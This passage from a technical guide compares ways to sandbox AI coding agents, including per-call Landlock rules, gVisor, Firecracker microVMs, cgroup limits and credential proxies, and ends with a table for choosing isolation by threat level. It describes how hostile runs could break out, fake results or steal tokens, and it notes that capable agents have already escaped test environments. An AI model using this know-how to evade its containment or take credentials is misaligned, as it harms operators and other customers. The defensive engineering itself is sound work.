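Only Sandlock's figure comes from its own makers. Wang and Zheng don't describe how they got the other four, so the table is useful only for rough comparison. Even the slowest tool would add less than 0.1% to run 17's eight-minute test suite. The delay matters for an agent that runs hundreds of commands lasting a few milliseconds each.

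Limits on the run and limits on each call work well together. The run gets a UID, a workspace, a cgroup and the widest permissions that any of its steps may have. Each call can then add a Landlock layer, which can only narrow those permissions. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex uses a simple division of this kind. It has network access and any secrets it needs during setup, then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts. For many projects, separating installation from everything else brings most of the benefit without separate rules for every command.

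### Replacing the shared kernel

gVisor and small virtual machines reduce a run's contact with the host's kernel. gVisor is a kernel written as an ordinary program. When run 17's tests open a file, gVisor handles the system call itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor is then inside a restricted process and still needs a way past the host's kernel.

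A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel on virtual hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its serverless computing services, runs small virtual machines called microVMs. It gives them very few virtual devices, so they start quickly and there is less code to attack. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel controls only that guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs a second flaw, in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

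| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the run's system calls | The host's kernel | gVisor | The guest's kernel |
| What an attacker must get past | The host's kernel | gVisor, then the host's kernel | Firecracker or KVM |
| Requirement on the host | Root, or user namespaces | No virtualisation hardware | Access to KVM |
| Main cost | Managing images | Slower system calls and some missing features | Memory and upkeep for a second kernel |

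gVisor's slowdown depends on the program. A test that spends its time on arithmetic makes few system calls and loses little, while a build that opens thousands of small files makes many. Wang and Zheng also mention compatibility problems with build tools that depend on details of Linux's behaviour. Ordinary agents do work in it. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three different agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, with a model server in another. An operator should run the project's own tests with and without gVisor, because somebody else's benchmark is unlikely to have the same mix of system calls.

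Some of run 17's layers change under gVisor. Synwire omits its usual seccomp profile there because gVisor already filters system calls, and combining them causes compatibility problems. The launcher also shouldn't assume that Landlock works inside gVisor, which has to implement each kernel feature itself. A launcher that fails closed will detect missing Landlock support on the first attempt.

Most of the supervisor's work stays the same with a microVM. Firecracker is an ordinary process on the host, so the supervisor can run it as UID 30017 inside run 17's cgroup, and `cgroup.kill` kills it and everything in the guest. This works even for a guest process in uninterruptible sleep, as long as Firecracker itself isn't stuck. Inside the guest, separate users and Landlock still protect one command's files from another, and Vercel uses separate users this way.

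The cgroup's memory limit should be somewhat higher than the guest's memory. If both are 4 GiB, Firecracker's own memory pushes the total over the limit, and the host may kill the whole virtual machine. When the tests use too much memory, the guest's kernel kills them and the host's `oom_kill` counter stays at 0. The supervisor then has to get the reason from inside the guest, where a hostile run that has become root could falsify it. A guest also tends to keep memory after the test that used it has finished, which makes it harder to fit extra runs on the host.

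Passing files in and out takes more work too. The supervisor can give the guest a disk image containing the project. It shouldn't mount that image on the host afterwards, because the host's kernel would have to interpret a filesystem that code in the guest may have deliberately corrupted. It's safer for a program in the guest to send the results over a connection, and for the supervisor to treat them as untrusted.

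A virtual machine doesn't protect anything the operator puts inside it. If the guest holds a cloud token and has internet access, a run can send the token out as easily as it could from a container. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project could steal any credential in the container, including the one for Codex.

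### How to choose

Whether to use a virtual machine depends largely on who supplies the code. A developer's own project is unlikely to contain a Linux kernel exploit, so the main risks are mistakes by the model and text that misleads it. The layers used in run 17 handle those risks well. A service that tests repositories submitted by strangers has to expect someone to try a kernel exploit, so it should use a virtual machine.

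The other users of the host matter just as much. If an agent damages a laptop, the person who started the agent bears the loss. On a shared server, one customer's run could expose another's code. Wang and Zheng say a microVM remains the right choice for hostile workloads from multiple customers, although their own tool would be faster. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computers such as virtual machines, and separate environments for users who mustn't share data. Each customer can have one virtual machine, with a separate UID for each run inside it. Twelve runs from three customers would then need three virtual machines instead of twelve, and a kernel exploit in one would expose only that customer's runs.

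The operator should first try to keep credentials out of the run by having a proxy add the key to each request, as OpenShell does for the model provider. The proxy should also limit what the run can do with the key. If a program needs a production credential in its memory, no sandbox around that program can keep the credential from it, so a short-lived token with few permissions reduces the damage more than a stronger boundary would.

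The model's ability also matters, since capable agents have already got past the isolation of test environments. A weak model will rarely turn a mistake into a working exploit. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the operator should assume it can attack the kernel even when every file in the project is harmless, particularly if its task involves security research.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
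|---|---|
| One developer's own project, with somebody watching | Bubblewrap or Landlock, seccomp and a clean environment |
| A team's own projects, running unattended | Run 17's layers, with a separate UID for each run |
| Unfamiliar packages or repositories on a machine that holds valuable data | gVisor or a microVM |
| Customers who don't trust one another | At least one microVM for each customer |
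| Security testing with a highly capable model | A virtual machine on a dedicated host, with a firewall on another machine and no production credentials |

If one company owns the host in the worked example and colleagues share it, run 17's layers are a reasonable choice. If the host accepts jobs from the public, each customer's runs should move into a virtual machine. The operator can keep the same launcher inside it, because one customer's runs still need protection from each other's mistakes.
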